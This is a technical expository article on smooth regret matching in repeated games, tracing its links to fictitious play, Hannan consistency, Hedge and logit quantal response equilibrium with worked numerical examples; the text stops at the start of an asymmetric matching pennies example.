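# Smooth regret matching and its convergence to quantal response equilibria in repeated games

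## Repeated games, regret and softmax choice

Smooth regret matching is a rule for learning to play a game by playing it repeatedly. After each round, a player works out, for every action, how much more they would have earned on average by always choosing it. The player then draws the next action at random, with higher probabilities for the actions that would have earned more. The sensitivity λ sets how strongly the probabilities favour those actions. The rule belongs to the theory of learning in games, which studies how players who start far from any equilibrium might or might not come to play one. Hart and Mas-Colell point out in *Simple Adaptive Strategies* (2012) that an equilibrium is a situation no player has a reason to leave, and that this definition does not explain how players got there.

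### Games and equilibria

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) sets out the standard definitions. A finite game has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function that assigns each player a number for every combination of actions. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. Players randomise independently, and the payoff of a mixed strategy is an expected value. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given the other players' strategies.

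A strategy profile x*, which assigns one strategy to each player, is a Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. This means that uᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative strategy xᵢ, where xᵢ* is player i's strategy in x* and x₋ᵢ* are the other players' strategies.

The example here is a small traffic game from Barakat (2025), *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*. Two drivers reach a crossing at the same time, and each can stop or go. The row driver's payoff is listed first.

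| | Other stops | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Go** | 1, 0 | −5, −5 |

Each driver's best response is to go if the other stops and to stop if the other goes, so there are two pure Nash equilibria, in each of which one driver goes and the other stops. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other driver goes with probability p, going earns (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p on average, while stopping earns 0. The two are equal at p = 1/6, so it is an equilibrium for each driver to go with probability 1/6. This equilibrium is poor because both drivers earn 0 on average and they crash in one round out of 36.

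A traffic light does better. Suppose it tells one driver to go and the other to stop, choosing which by a fair coin. The result is a joint distribution over pairs of actions, and no pair of independent mixed strategies can produce it, because independent drivers who each go half the time would sometimes go together. It is, however, a coarse correlated equilibrium, a concept that Barakat credits to Moulin and Vial (1978): a joint distribution of play under which no player gains on average by committing beforehand to one fixed action. Obeying the light earns 0.5. Always stopping earns 0. Always going earns 1 half the time and −5 the other half, or −2 on average. (Barakat's notes put this last figure at 0.5, leaving out the crashes, but the light passes the test either way.)

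Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent, but some coarse correlated equilibria are far from being Nash equilibria. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which players use only strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the others do. The stricter *correlated equilibrium*, due to Aumann (1974), rules this out by also letting players reconsider after they see their own signal. The traffic light is a correlated equilibrium too, since a driver who sees red knows that the other has green.

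### Playing the same game many times

In a "repeated game" here, learners play the same game many times, reacting to what has happened without planning threats, rewards or reputations. Hart and Mas-Colell restrict themselves to such simple adaptive strategies because most full strategies for a long interaction, which prescribe a move after every possible history, are far too complex for anyone to use. They do not require the simple strategies to be optimal. Textbooks usually treat a repeated game as a single larger game. The rules stay the same from round to round and only the history grows, as Rasmusen (2005) puts it in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, and players can base their strategies on that history. For example, one player might cooperate today because the other would punish a betrayal tomorrow.

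*Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) explains why a player might not try to steer an opponent's future behaviour, using an argument that goes back to work by Fudenberg and Kreps in 1993. In a large population whose members meet at random and anonymously, a player is unlikely to face the current opponent again for a long time, or even to face someone whom that opponent has influenced, so it is not worth giving up payoff now to teach the opponent a lesson. This argument is good for large populations but has little force when the same two players meet in every round. In that case, the players' lack of foresight has to be assumed, which may or may not be plausible.

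### Regret

Take one player, and let xₜ be that player's mixed strategy in round t and yₜ what the others do in that round. The *instantaneous regret* for an action a is the payoff that a would have earned, minus the payoff of the strategy in use:

rₜ(a) = u(a, yₜ) − u(xₜ, yₜ)

Adding these up over the rounds so far gives the *summed regret*, and dividing by the number of rounds gives the *time-averaged regret*:

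Sₜ(a) = r₁(a) + r₂(a) + … + rₜ(a)

Rₜ(a) = Sₜ(a) / t

The names for regret vary across the literature. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, call the average "cumulative" regret, while in Farina's (2023) lecture notes, *Learning in Games*, the cumulated regret is the sum. The difference matters a good deal when softmax is used. Some authors also compute regret from the actions the players drew instead of their mixed strategies, which makes regret noisier but doesn't change its meaning.

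Suppose the row driver has played stop, go, stop, go against a driver who stopped all four times. The row driver has earned 2. Always going would have earned 4 and always stopping 0, so the summed regrets are 2 for going and −2 for stopping, and the averages are 0.5 and −0.5. A negative regret means the player has done better than they would have by always playing that action.

The regret calculation holds the other players' actions fixed. It estimates the payoff this player would have received by always going if the other driver had acted exactly as before, although a real opponent might well have reacted. Regret therefore suits learners who treat the other players as part of the environment, but not players who use threats to influence each other.

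To compute regret, a player needs to know their own payoff function and see what the others did, but need not know the others' payoff functions. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000), which introduced regret matching, states the same requirements. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, contrasts this with a more restrictive setting in which players see only the payoffs they receive. These players don't know what another action would have earned, so they have to estimate regret from the rounds in which they tried it. The formula of Hu and colleagues requires different information because it uses expected payoffs against the average strategy of the neighbouring populations.

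The frequencies with which each combination of actions has occurred form a joint distribution. Under that distribution, a player's average gain from committing to action a is exactly Rₜ(a), computed from the actions drawn. So if no player has positive average regret for any action, the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and if all regrets shrink towards zero or below, the record approaches the set of such equilibria. Barakat traces this result to Hannan (1957). It applies only to the record of play, and coarse correlated equilibrium is a lenient standard, as the dominated-action example showed.

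### Softmax

Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities. If z(a) is the score of action a, then

p(a) = exp(λ z(a)) / Σ exp(λ z(b))

where the sum runs over all actions b. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, collect its basic properties. As λ approaches 0, the probabilities become equal, whatever the scores. As λ goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the action with the highest score, provided that there is a single highest one. Gao and Pavel call λ the inverse temperature, after its counterpart in physics; Hu and colleagues call the same quantity the temperature.

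With two actions, the choice probabilities depend on the scores only through the gap between them, and the better action gets probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × gap)). For a gap of 1, that is 50% at λ = 0, about 73% at λ = 1, 88% at λ = 2 and 99.3% at λ = 5. Since λ multiplies payoffs, doubling every payoff in the game has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ can't be interpreted without knowing the units of payoff.

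Adding the same constant to every score does not change the softmax probabilities. When the scores are regrets, the player's own earnings are such a constant, because the regret formula subtracts them from every action's payoff. In the traffic example, the difference in average regret between going and stopping is 1 regardless of how the row driver has behaved.

Softmax can also be seen as a compromise between a high expected score and an even spread of probability. Gao and Pavel recall that it is the only distribution that maximises the expected score plus 1/λ times the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Entropy over n actions is at most log n, so a softmax player's expected score is at most (log n)/λ below the best available. With two actions and λ = 2, this bound is about 0.35, and the row driver facing a gap of 1 loses 0.12.

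If the other driver always stops, a player who applies softmax to *average* regret with λ = 2 goes 88% of the time after both 4 and 400 rounds. Farina's notes describe the multiplicative weights algorithm, or Hedge, which instead applies softmax to *summed* regret times a learning rate η. With η = 0.1, the probability of going is 60% after 4 rounds and 98% after 40, and after 400 it differs from 1 only in the eighteenth decimal place. Using a fixed η on summed regret is equivalent to using a sensitivity of ηt on average regret after t rounds, so the sensitivity keeps growing. Smooth regret matching uses average regret and keeps λ fixed, so the player never stops making mistakes.

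### Day-to-day play and its average

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each side half the time. Suppose they cycle through heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads, and repeat. Over each cycle, each player shows heads in half of the rounds, so the time-averaged play matches the Nash equilibrium. But the round-by-round play never comes near it, and an opponent who noticed the pattern could win every round.

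Some established learning rules produce cycles of this kind. Mertikopoulos and colleagues study a family of continuous-time rules that includes the continuous version of Hedge. They prove that in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, such as matching pennies, almost every path of play repeatedly returns near its starting point. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) shows that in two-player games of this type, the time average of every path still converges to the Nash equilibria. The difference between play and its average is greater when players update in discrete rounds on the actions they actually draw. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) prove that two players who use Hedge with fixed learning rates spend almost all their time close to pure strategies, even as their averages approach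 approximate equilibrium.

Average play can also converge to a Nash equilibrium while the players earn less than they would in that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine describe a game in which both players earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they agree. Both use fictitious play, which means best responding to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. From suitable starting beliefs, both choose A, then both choose B, and they keep alternating forever. Each player's frequencies tend to one half, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, but both earn 0 in every round instead of the equilibrium average of 0.5. Either player would have averaged 0.5 by always choosing A, so both have positive regret and their joint record of play is not even a coarse correlated equilibrium.

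A softmax response to averages removes the jumps, because the strategy is a continuous function of the averages. If the averages settle, period-by-period play settles too. Fudenberg and Levine note that a softmax version of fictitious play can reach the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies in period-by-period play, which the exact version cannot do. Whether the averages settle is a harder question, and the answer depends on the game.

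### Three classes of games

In a two-player *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss, so u₁ = −u₂. Matching pennies is the standard example. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, such a game has a value, which is the payoff that the first player can guarantee and the second player can prevent them from exceeding. The first player receives this payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

A *potential game*, as defined by Monderer and Shapley (1996), has a single function Φ of all players' actions such that whenever one player switches action, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in Φ. The traffic game is a potential game, with Φ equal to 0 when both drivers stop, 1 when exactly one goes and −4 when both go. Its two pure equilibria are the outcomes where Φ is highest. Matching pennies has no potential, because each step in the four-step cycle above is a switch by one player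 who gains 2, so Φ would have to rise by 8 over the cycle and also return to its starting value.

In a *network game*, each player occupies a node of a graph and plays a two-player game with each neighbor. A player uses the same strategy in all of these games and receives the sum of the payoffs. Hu and colleagues use the average instead, and also let each node represent a whole population. The network is zero-sum if the game on every edge is zero-sum. A game is a weighted zero-sum or weighted potential game if multiplying each player's payoffs by a suitable positive constant makes it a zero-sum or potential game.

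A pure Nash equilibrium cannot be a resting point for a player with a finite λ, because softmax gives every action some probability. In the traffic game at λ = 2, play can instead settle where one driver goes 88% of the time and the other goes about once in 5,000 rounds, with each responding by softmax to the other's actual behavior. Such a point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. The existence of this equilibrium does not guarantee that players reach it, which leaves open where play ends up when every player applies softmax to regret.

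## From fictitious play to softmax on regrets, 1951 to 2001

The earliest precursor of smooth regret matching is fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly best responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. George Brown proposed it in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and a 1951 book chapter as a way to compute a game's solution. Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach an equilibrium in zero-sum games, and Miyasawa later proved the same for games with two players and two actions each. Shapley gave an example of a game with three actions per player in which the frequencies never settle. Berger (2006) recounts this history, including Shapley's example.

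### How an opponent can exploit fictitious play

Those results apply when both players follow the rule. Fictitious play can do very badly against an opponent who does something else. Faure and Benaïm (2011), in *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play*, use a version of matching pennies in which the player earns 1 for matching the opponent's coin and 0 otherwise. The player's initial belief counts as one round of evidence, with one third on heads and two thirds on tails. The opponent alternates, starting with heads.

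| Round | Weight on heads | Weight on tails | Player | Opponent | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Tails | Heads | 0 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | Heads | Tails | 0 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 5/3 | Tails | Heads | 0 |
| 4 | 7/3 | 5/3 | Heads | Tails | 0 |

This goes on forever, and the player never earns anything. Always choosing heads would have earned 1 in half the rounds, so the average regret tends to 1/2. The opponent doesn't need to know what rule the player is using, or even to observe the player's choices.

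The loss comes from switching. A player who could add the coming round's outcome to the record before choosing the best action on it would never have positive regret. Fictitious play uses the record without that outcome, so its choice differs only when the outcome changes which action is best. Leaving aside the starting belief, its total regret is at most the number of these changes times the largest possible difference in payoff. In the example, the best action changes every round. In *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, Fudenberg and Levine (1995) found that fictitious play does nearly as well as the best fixed action if it switches infrequently.

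Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, point out that an opponent can defeat any deterministic rule by predicting the player's next action and choosing the response that is worst for the player. Changing how the rule breaks ties or sets starting beliefs would therefore not solve the problem. In matching pennies, the player would earn 0 in every round, while always playing the better of heads and tails would have earned at least 1/2 on average. A player who wants a guarantee against every opponent has to randomise.

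### Hannan's guarantee

Hannan proved in 1957 that randomising is enough. Some rules ensure, with probability 1 and whatever the other players do, that

lim sup maxₐ Rₜ(a) ≤ 0 as t → ∞

A rule is Hannan consistent if its largest average regret eventually drops below any positive number and stays there. Fudenberg and Levine call this universal consistency. A rule is ε-consistent if the same holds for any number greater than ε. Blackwell found another consistent rule at about the same time, using his theory of games with vector payoffs.

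The guarantee is that a player will do about as well as the best single action would have done. Perchet (2018), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, explains why the guarantee has to be relative. The environment might give every action a payoff of zero in every round, so no rule can guarantee a fixed level of payoff against all opponents.

Hannan's condition can be easy to satisfy. Against the alternating opponent, a player satisfies it by winning half of the rounds, although anyone who spotted the pattern would win all of them. Fudenberg and Levine address this by letting the player sort rounds into categories and keep separate frequencies for each. A player who sorts by the opponent's previous action can see that tails always follows heads and heads always follows tails. The number of categories has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because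 if each round had its own category, satisfying the condition in every category would require perfect prediction.

Sorting rounds does not account for a player's ability to influence the opponent. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects has no regret, because defecting earns more than cooperating against either of the opponent's actions. But if the opponent copies the player's previous move, always cooperating would earn far more in the long run.

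### Exponential fictitious play

Hannan's theorem left open whether a consistent rule could look like something a person might do. Fudenberg and Levine's answer in 1995 was to keep the frequencies of fictitious play and replace the best response with softmax. If ȳₜ is the record of the opponent's frequencies after t rounds, the player chooses a with probability

pₜ₊₁(a) = exp(λ u(a, ȳₜ)) / Σ exp(λ u(b, ȳₜ))

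They derive the formula by maximising expected payoff against the record plus 1/λ times the entropy, −Σ p(a) ln p(a). Setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero, with a multiplier μ for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, gives

u(a, ȳₜ) − (1/λ)(ln p(a) + 1) − μ = 0

So ln p(a) equals λu(a, ȳₜ) plus a constant that is the same for every action, which is the softmax formula. Any smooth, strictly concave function can replace entropy if its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, since every action then keeps a positive probability. The rules in this wider family are called smooth fictitious play, but here the name refers only to the softmax version.

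Against the alternating opponent, the frequencies of heads and tails approach one half, so their payoffs against the record become almost equal. Softmax with a fixed λ then chooses each side about half the time, whereas fictitious play would switch from one to the other. The player wins about half of the rounds and the regret goes to zero. Other opponents can cause more regret, but Fudenberg and Levine proved that for any ε > 0 a high enough λ makes the rule ε-consistent.

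### Regret matching

In the main procedure of Hart and Mas-Colell's 2000 article, players use their regrets directly to decide whether to switch from their last action. Suppose a driver went in the last round. The driver's regret is how much higher their average payoff would have been if they had stopped in every round where they went. If the regret is positive, they switch to stopping with a probability proportional to it. If it is not positive, they go again. The constant of proportionality is small enough that there is always some chance of repeating the last action. When all players follow this procedure, the record of play converges with probability 1 to the set of correlated equilibria.

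The chance of repeating an action can keep players from cycling forever. Suppose two players each earn 1 if their actions agree and 0 if they differ, and they start with different actions. If both switched whenever an alternative looked better, they would swap actions in every round and never agree. If one player repeats an action while the other switches, their actions agree and the cycle ends.

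The article also contains a simpler rule, and this is the one that the name regret matching refers to here. It uses the plain average regret for each action, without regard to what the player did last. Writing R⁺ for a regret with negative values replaced by zero, the player chooses a with probability

pₜ₊₁(a) = Rₜ⁺(a) / Σ Rₜ⁺(b)

and chooses arbitrarily if no regret is positive. Hart and Mas-Colell show that this rule is Hannan-consistent, with no ε left over.

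The proof relies on Blackwell's theory, but for this rule the main step is short. Instantaneous regrets always average to zero under the strategy that the player is using:

Σ p(a) r(a) = Σ p(a) u(a, y) − u(p, y) = 0

This is true whatever the opponents do. Since regret matching makes p proportional to the positive regrets, the list of new regrets is at right angles to the list of positive summed regrets, S⁺. By Pythagoras, adding one to the other increases the squared length by no more than the squared length of the new list:

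|S⁺ₜ₊₁|² ≤ |S⁺ₜ|² + |rₜ₊₁|²

If no two payoffs differ by more than D and there are n actions, the squared length after t rounds is at most tnD². The largest average regret is therefore at most D√(n/t). With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, it is below 0.1 after 300 rounds. (If the player computes regret from the actions drawn, random noise of the same order comes on top.)

Hart and Mas-Colell stress that regret matching is a "better-reply" rule: players give substantial probability to every action that would have earned more than they actually did, and none to those that would have earned less. Hart and Mas-Colell contrast this with smooth fictitious play, which they describe as very close to fictitious play. That description fits the high λ needed for a small ε, but at low λ a softmax player also spreads probability widely, including over actions with negative regret.

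### The same regrets under both rules

Suppose three actions would have earned 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 on average against the opponents' record so far, and the player earned an average of 0.5. The regrets are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4. If the player had instead earned nothing against the same record, through bad timing like that of the fictitious player above, every regret would be 0.5 higher.

| Player's average earnings | Regrets | Regret matching | Softmax, λ = 1 | Softmax, λ = 5 |
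|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3, −0.1, −0.4 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.46, 0.31, 0.23 | 0.86, 0.12, 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.62, 0.31, 0.08 | 0.46, 0.31, 0.23 | 0.86, 0.12, 0.03 |

A player using regret matching chooses only among actions that would have earned more than the player actually did. A player who has earned 0.5 therefore plays only the first action, while one who has earned nothing mixes among all three. A softmax player uses the same probabilities in both cases.

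The reason is that softmax ignores any constant added to every score, and the player's average earnings Ūₜ are such a constant:

Rₜ(a) = u(a, ȳₜ) − Ūₜ

In the softmax formula, exp(−λŪₜ) multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels, leaving exponential fictitious play. Hu and colleagues present smooth regret matching as a generalisation of regret matching that allows negative regrets and selects actions by softmax, but for a player who sees the others' actions, it gives the same probabilities in every round as Fudenberg and Levine's 1995 rule. Such a player can run it without recording their own earnings, and theorems about smooth fictitious play with a fixed λ apply directly.

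With three or more players, the identity holds only if the record ȳₜ contains the frequencies of *combinations* of the others' actions, because regret is computed from these. Many versions of fictitious play instead keep a separate record for each opponent and treat the opponents as independent. Suppose a player can bet that two opponents will show the same side of a coin, earning 1 if they do and 0 if not, or decline and earn 0.6. The opponents have so far alternated between both showing heads and both showing tails. On the joint record the bet wins every time, so a softmax player with λ = 5 bets 88% of the time. On separate records each opponent shows heads half the time, so the bet seems to be worth only 0.5 and the same player bets 38% of the time.

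Fudenberg and Levine treat the opponents' combined actions as a single outcome, which preserves the identity. They also note that the two kinds of record are equivalent in Jordan's three-player version of matching pennies, because each player's payoff depends on only one opponent. The two are also equivalent in network games, where a player's payoff is a sum over two-player games, so recording each neighbour's action frequencies separately is enough.

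The other limit is that players who see only the payoff of the action they chose have to estimate u(a, ȳₜ). In *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1999) suggest dividing each payoff by the probability of the action that earned it. If a player chooses an action with probability 0.1 and earns 0.5, the round counts as 5 for that action, and rounds without the action count as 0. The estimate is right on average, since 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. But a player who tried the action only in the first of two rounds would estimate its average payoff at 2.5, even if no payoff in the game is above 1.

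The player's own earnings still cancel in the softmax formula, but the remaining estimates depend on which actions the player happened to try and how probable those actions were, so this is no longer fictitious play against a record of frequencies. Players can still learn from such estimates. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, modify regret matching for players who know only their own actions and past payoffs, and obtain records of play whose limits are correlated equilibria. Marks (2008), in *No-Regret Learning and Game-Theoretic Equilibria*, gives a general way to convert no-regret algorithms that use full feedback into ones that use only the player's own rewards.

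### The price of a fixed sensitivity

Softmax is simple to use and never jumps, but with a fixed λ it does not eliminate regret. To find out how much can remain, take the function

Φ(R) = (1/λ) ln Σ exp(λR(a))

Φ is a smoothed maximum of the regrets. It is never below the largest regret and never more than (ln n)/λ above it. Its slope with respect to R(a) is the softmax probability p(a), so Φ can be used to track how regrets change under the rule.

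After one more round, the average regrets move by a small step towards the new instantaneous regrets:

Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ + (rₜ₊₁ − Rₜ) / (t + 1)

To first order, Φ changes by the slope times this step, or (Σ p(a) rₜ₊₁(a) − Σ p(a) Rₜ(a)) / (t + 1). The first sum is zero for every opponent, as before. For the second, substituting the softmax formula into the definition of entropy H(p) gives

Σ p(a) Rₜ(a) = Φ(Rₜ) − H(p)/λ

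Since entropy is at most ln n, the change in Φ is at most

((ln n)/λ − Φ(Rₜ)) / (t + 1)

Whenever Φ is above (ln n)/λ, this pulls it down. The first-order approximation leaves out a correction of order λ/t² per round, which is too small to matter in the long run. The largest regret never exceeds Φ, so in the limit it is at most (ln n)/λ, whatever the opponents do.

With three actions, the bound is 0.22 at λ = 5 and 1.10 at λ = 1. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no regret can exceed 1, so the bound at λ = 1 rules nothing out. Faure and Benaïm prove a continuous-time inequality of the same form, with 1/λ in place of (ln n)/λ. The 1/λ term suits a smoothing function that never exceeds 1, but entropy can exceed 1 when there are three or more actions.

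The bound is a worst case, and regret is lower against simple opponents. Suppose there are two actions and the opponent's behaviour is constant, so that one action is always better by g. The softmax player chooses the worse action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(λg)) and loses g / (1 + exp(λg)) per round on average. This loss is largest when λg is about 1.28, where it is about 0.28/λ, compared with a bound of 0.69/λ. But it is positive for every g above zero and does not shrink over time, so the rule has some long-run regret that no better proof could remove.

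### Hart and Mas-Colell's general class

Regret matching removes regret completely and softmax with a fixed λ does not. Hart and Mas-Colell looked for the property that makes the difference, in the 1999 working paper that the *Journal of Economic Theory* published in 2001. They consider rules in which the player's probabilities depend only on the current average regrets. Such a rule is stationary: the same regrets lead to the same probabilities in round 10 and in round 10,000. They prove that it is Hannan-consistent in every finite game if it meets two conditions whenever some regret is positive:

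- **Gradient condition.** The probabilities are proportional to the slopes of some continuously differentiable function P of the regrets.
- **Better-reply condition.** The average of the regrets, weighted by the probabilities, is positive. Equivalently, the player's new strategy would have earned more against the record than the player did earn.

For regret matching, P is the length of the list of positive regrets. Replacing the squares in this length with p-th powers, for any p above 1, gives a family of consistent rules. Each rule makes the probabilities proportional to the positive regrets raised to the power p − 1, and regret matching is the case p = 2. With p = 3, the regrets 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 from the second row of the table give probabilities of 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. As p grows, the player concentrates increasingly on the action with the highest regret.

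Always choosing the action with the highest regret is fictitious play, because subtracting the player's earnings from every payoff doesn't change which is highest. Here P is the largest regret, which has a kink wherever two actions tie for it, so P fails the gradient condition. The alternating opponent exploits the player at these same ties.

For softmax, the function Φ meets the gradient condition, but the better-reply condition can fail. If the player in the earlier example, whose three actions would have earned 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, has earned 0.7, the first action still has a regret of 0.1. At λ = 1 the softmax player still chooses the actions with probabilities 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, which would have earned only 0.52 against the opponents' past play. If the opponents' frequencies stay the same, a player who continues like this does worse than before, and regret rises.

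Corollary 8 of the working paper shows that no regret-based rule can satisfy both conditions while ignoring the player's realised average payoff. The proof works with the surfaces on which P is constant. The better-reply condition forces P to be constant along the boundary of the region where no regret is positive, and this boundary has a sharp corner. If the rule ignores the player's earnings, adding the same number to every regret leaves the probabilities unchanged, so every other surface on which P is constant is a shifted copy of that boundary, with the same corner. P then depends only on the largest regret, so the rule is fictitious play again and P has kinks.

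Hart and Mas-Colell draw the broader conclusion that a player who ignores realised payoffs cannot have Hannan's guarantee in every game. This conclusion requires the two conditions to be indispensable as well as sufficient. They give counterexamples to show that the conditions are indispensable, but for one part of the gradient condition their only example is in the wider setting of vector payoffs. They remark that a version with regrets would be easy, "though painful", to construct.

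A simple case leads to the same conclusion without either condition. If the opponent repeats one action forever, each of the player's actions has a constant payoff. Under a stationary rule that ignores earnings, the player then has the same information in every round and uses the same probabilities, so regret vanishes only if all the probability is on the best action. The constant payoffs could be any numbers, so a rule that works in every game has to choose the best action for every list of payoffs. Apart from ties, such a rule is fictitious play, which is not consistent.

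The player therefore has to give something up. Fudenberg and Levine accept a small ε. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that a player can instead take realised payoffs into account and stay close to fictitious play by using the family above with a large p. In a footnote, they also mention nonstationary rules that reduce ε over time.

### Averaging and summing

The best-known rule that changes with time is Hedge, also called exponential weights. According to *A continuous-time approach to online optimization* (2014), it goes back to work on prediction by Littlestone and Warmuth and, independently, Vovk. Hedge applies softmax to summed regret Sₜ(a) or, since the player's earnings cancel here too, to summed payoffs. With a fixed learning rate η, it is smooth regret matching with sensitivity λₜ = ηt. Substituting this into the bound (ln n)/λ gives an average regret of at most (ln n)/(ηt), or a summed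 regret of at most (ln n)/η for all time. This is correct in continuous time. The function (1/η) ln Σ exp(ηS(a)) starts at (ln n)/η and stays constant because instantaneous regrets average to zero under the player's strategy. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) cites this constant bound as the reason exponential weights became a standard method of no-regret learning.

Playing in discrete rounds adds an error because the player takes a step of fixed size in response to each outcome. For payoffs between 0 and 1, this error is at most η/8 per round. With three actions and η = 0.1, the average regret after 1,000 rounds is at most 0.011 + 0.0125, and only the 0.011 shrinks with further play. To remove the 0.0125 as well, a player can lower η over time, for example in proportion to 1/√t, so that λₜ grows like √t. Faure and Benaïm prove consistency for a range of sensitivities that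 grow more slowly than t.

The two rules also differ in where play can come to rest. Hedge gradually abandons an action that is worse by a constant amount, while under averaging that action keeps a fixed probability. The update for average regret shows why: each round brings in new payoffs but also shrinks the old average slightly. Measure time by s = ln t, and let z(a) be λ times the average payoff of action a. The update then becomes approximately

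dz/ds = λu − z

where u is the list of current payoffs. Hedge, on its own ordinary clock, has the equation dz/dt = ηu, without the −z that makes old scores fade.

*Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) describes rules with such a term as having exponential forgetting. In smooth regret matching the forgetting is only apparent, because all rounds keep equal weight and each one matters less only because there are more of them. The equation is the same, though, and *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) works out its resting points. If scores z change at the rate kp − az, where p is the payoffs and k and a are positive constants, they are constant only when z = (k/a)p. Smooth regret matching has k = λ and a = 1. So if every player uses the rule and all the scores stop changing, each player's strategy is a softmax response, with sensitivity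 λ, to what the others are currently playing.

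## Quantal response equilibrium: bounded rationality as an equilibrium condition, from 1995

At a fixed point of smooth regret matching, every player's strategy is a softmax response to the others' strategies. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, derived the same condition from the statistical models that economists use for individual decisions, such as which route to take to work. In these models, people usually but not always pick the better option. McKelvey and Palfrey applied them to games by assuming that players choose in this noisy way and expect each other to do so.

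### Definition and existence

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, restate the general definition. Each player adds a random disturbance to the expected payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest total. The disturbances average zero, have a continuous distribution and are independent across players, and each player sees only their own. For any list of expected payoffs, this procedure gives a probability for each action. The map from payoffs to probabilities is the player's quantal response function Pᵢ. A profile x* is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) if, for every player i,

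xᵢ* = Pᵢ(uᵢ(·, x₋ᵢ*))

where uᵢ(·, x₋ᵢ*) lists the expected payoffs of player i's actions against the others' strategies. In the logit version, Pᵢ is softmax:

xᵢ(a) = exp(λuᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(λuᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ))

The payoffs on the right side of this equation depend on the other players' probabilities, which depend in turn on xᵢ, so the equation does not give xᵢ directly. The equations for all players have to hold at once, and in most games solving them requires a computer.

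A solution always exists in a finite game. The right-hand sides define a continuous map from the set of mixed-strategy profiles to itself. This set is closed, bounded and convex, so by Brouwer's theorem the map has at least one fixed point, which is a QRE. Some games have several when λ is high.

### Noisy choices, correct beliefs

Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, separate Nash equilibrium into three assumptions: players form beliefs about what others will do, they respond optimally to those beliefs, and the beliefs are accurate. QRE relaxes only optimal response. Friedman and Mauersberger likewise describe it as allowing mistakes in best responding while keeping the consistency of an equilibrium.

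QRE is an odd description of someone thinking about a game for the first time, because the player can't reliably pick the better of two actions yet knows the exact probability of every mistake the others will make. An alternative is noisy belief equilibrium, which Friedman (2019) compares with QRE. It puts the noise in the beliefs instead of the actions. Correct beliefs are easier to justify when players learn, though. A player who uses smooth regret matching responds to the record of past play, and if everyone's strategy settles, that record comes to match what the others are currently doing.

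Players in a QRE take each other's mistakes into account, so their average behaviour can be far from the Nash equilibrium. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, give the example of two firms that choose prices between 60 and 160. The cheaper firm sells one unit, and the other has to match its price and sells only α units. Each firm gains by slightly undercutting the other, so in the only Nash equilibrium both charge 60, whether α is 0.2 or 0.8. In the logit QRE, with a λ estimated from an earlier experiment, the average price is 78 for α = 0.2 and 128 for α = 0.8. When α is high, a firm loses little if its rival undercuts it, so it charges high prices more often, which makes high prices more profitable for its rival too.

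Noise can even reverse the direction of a Nash prediction. Suppose N people each decide whether to give up 0.2 to provide something worth 0.8 to everyone, and one volunteer is enough. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, people volunteer so much less often in large groups that the chance of no volunteer rises from 12.5% with 3 people to 22% with 12. In the symmetric QRE at λ = 10, this chance is also 12.5% with 3 people but falls to about 6% with 12. Volunteering never lowers a person's expected payoff by more than 0.2, so each person volunteers with probability at least 1/(1 + exp(2)), or about 12%, however large the group is.

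### Asymmetric matching pennies

In the following game, the row player wants to match the column player's side and the column player wants to avoid a match, but the stakes differ between the outcomes. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, −4 | −2, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, −4 |

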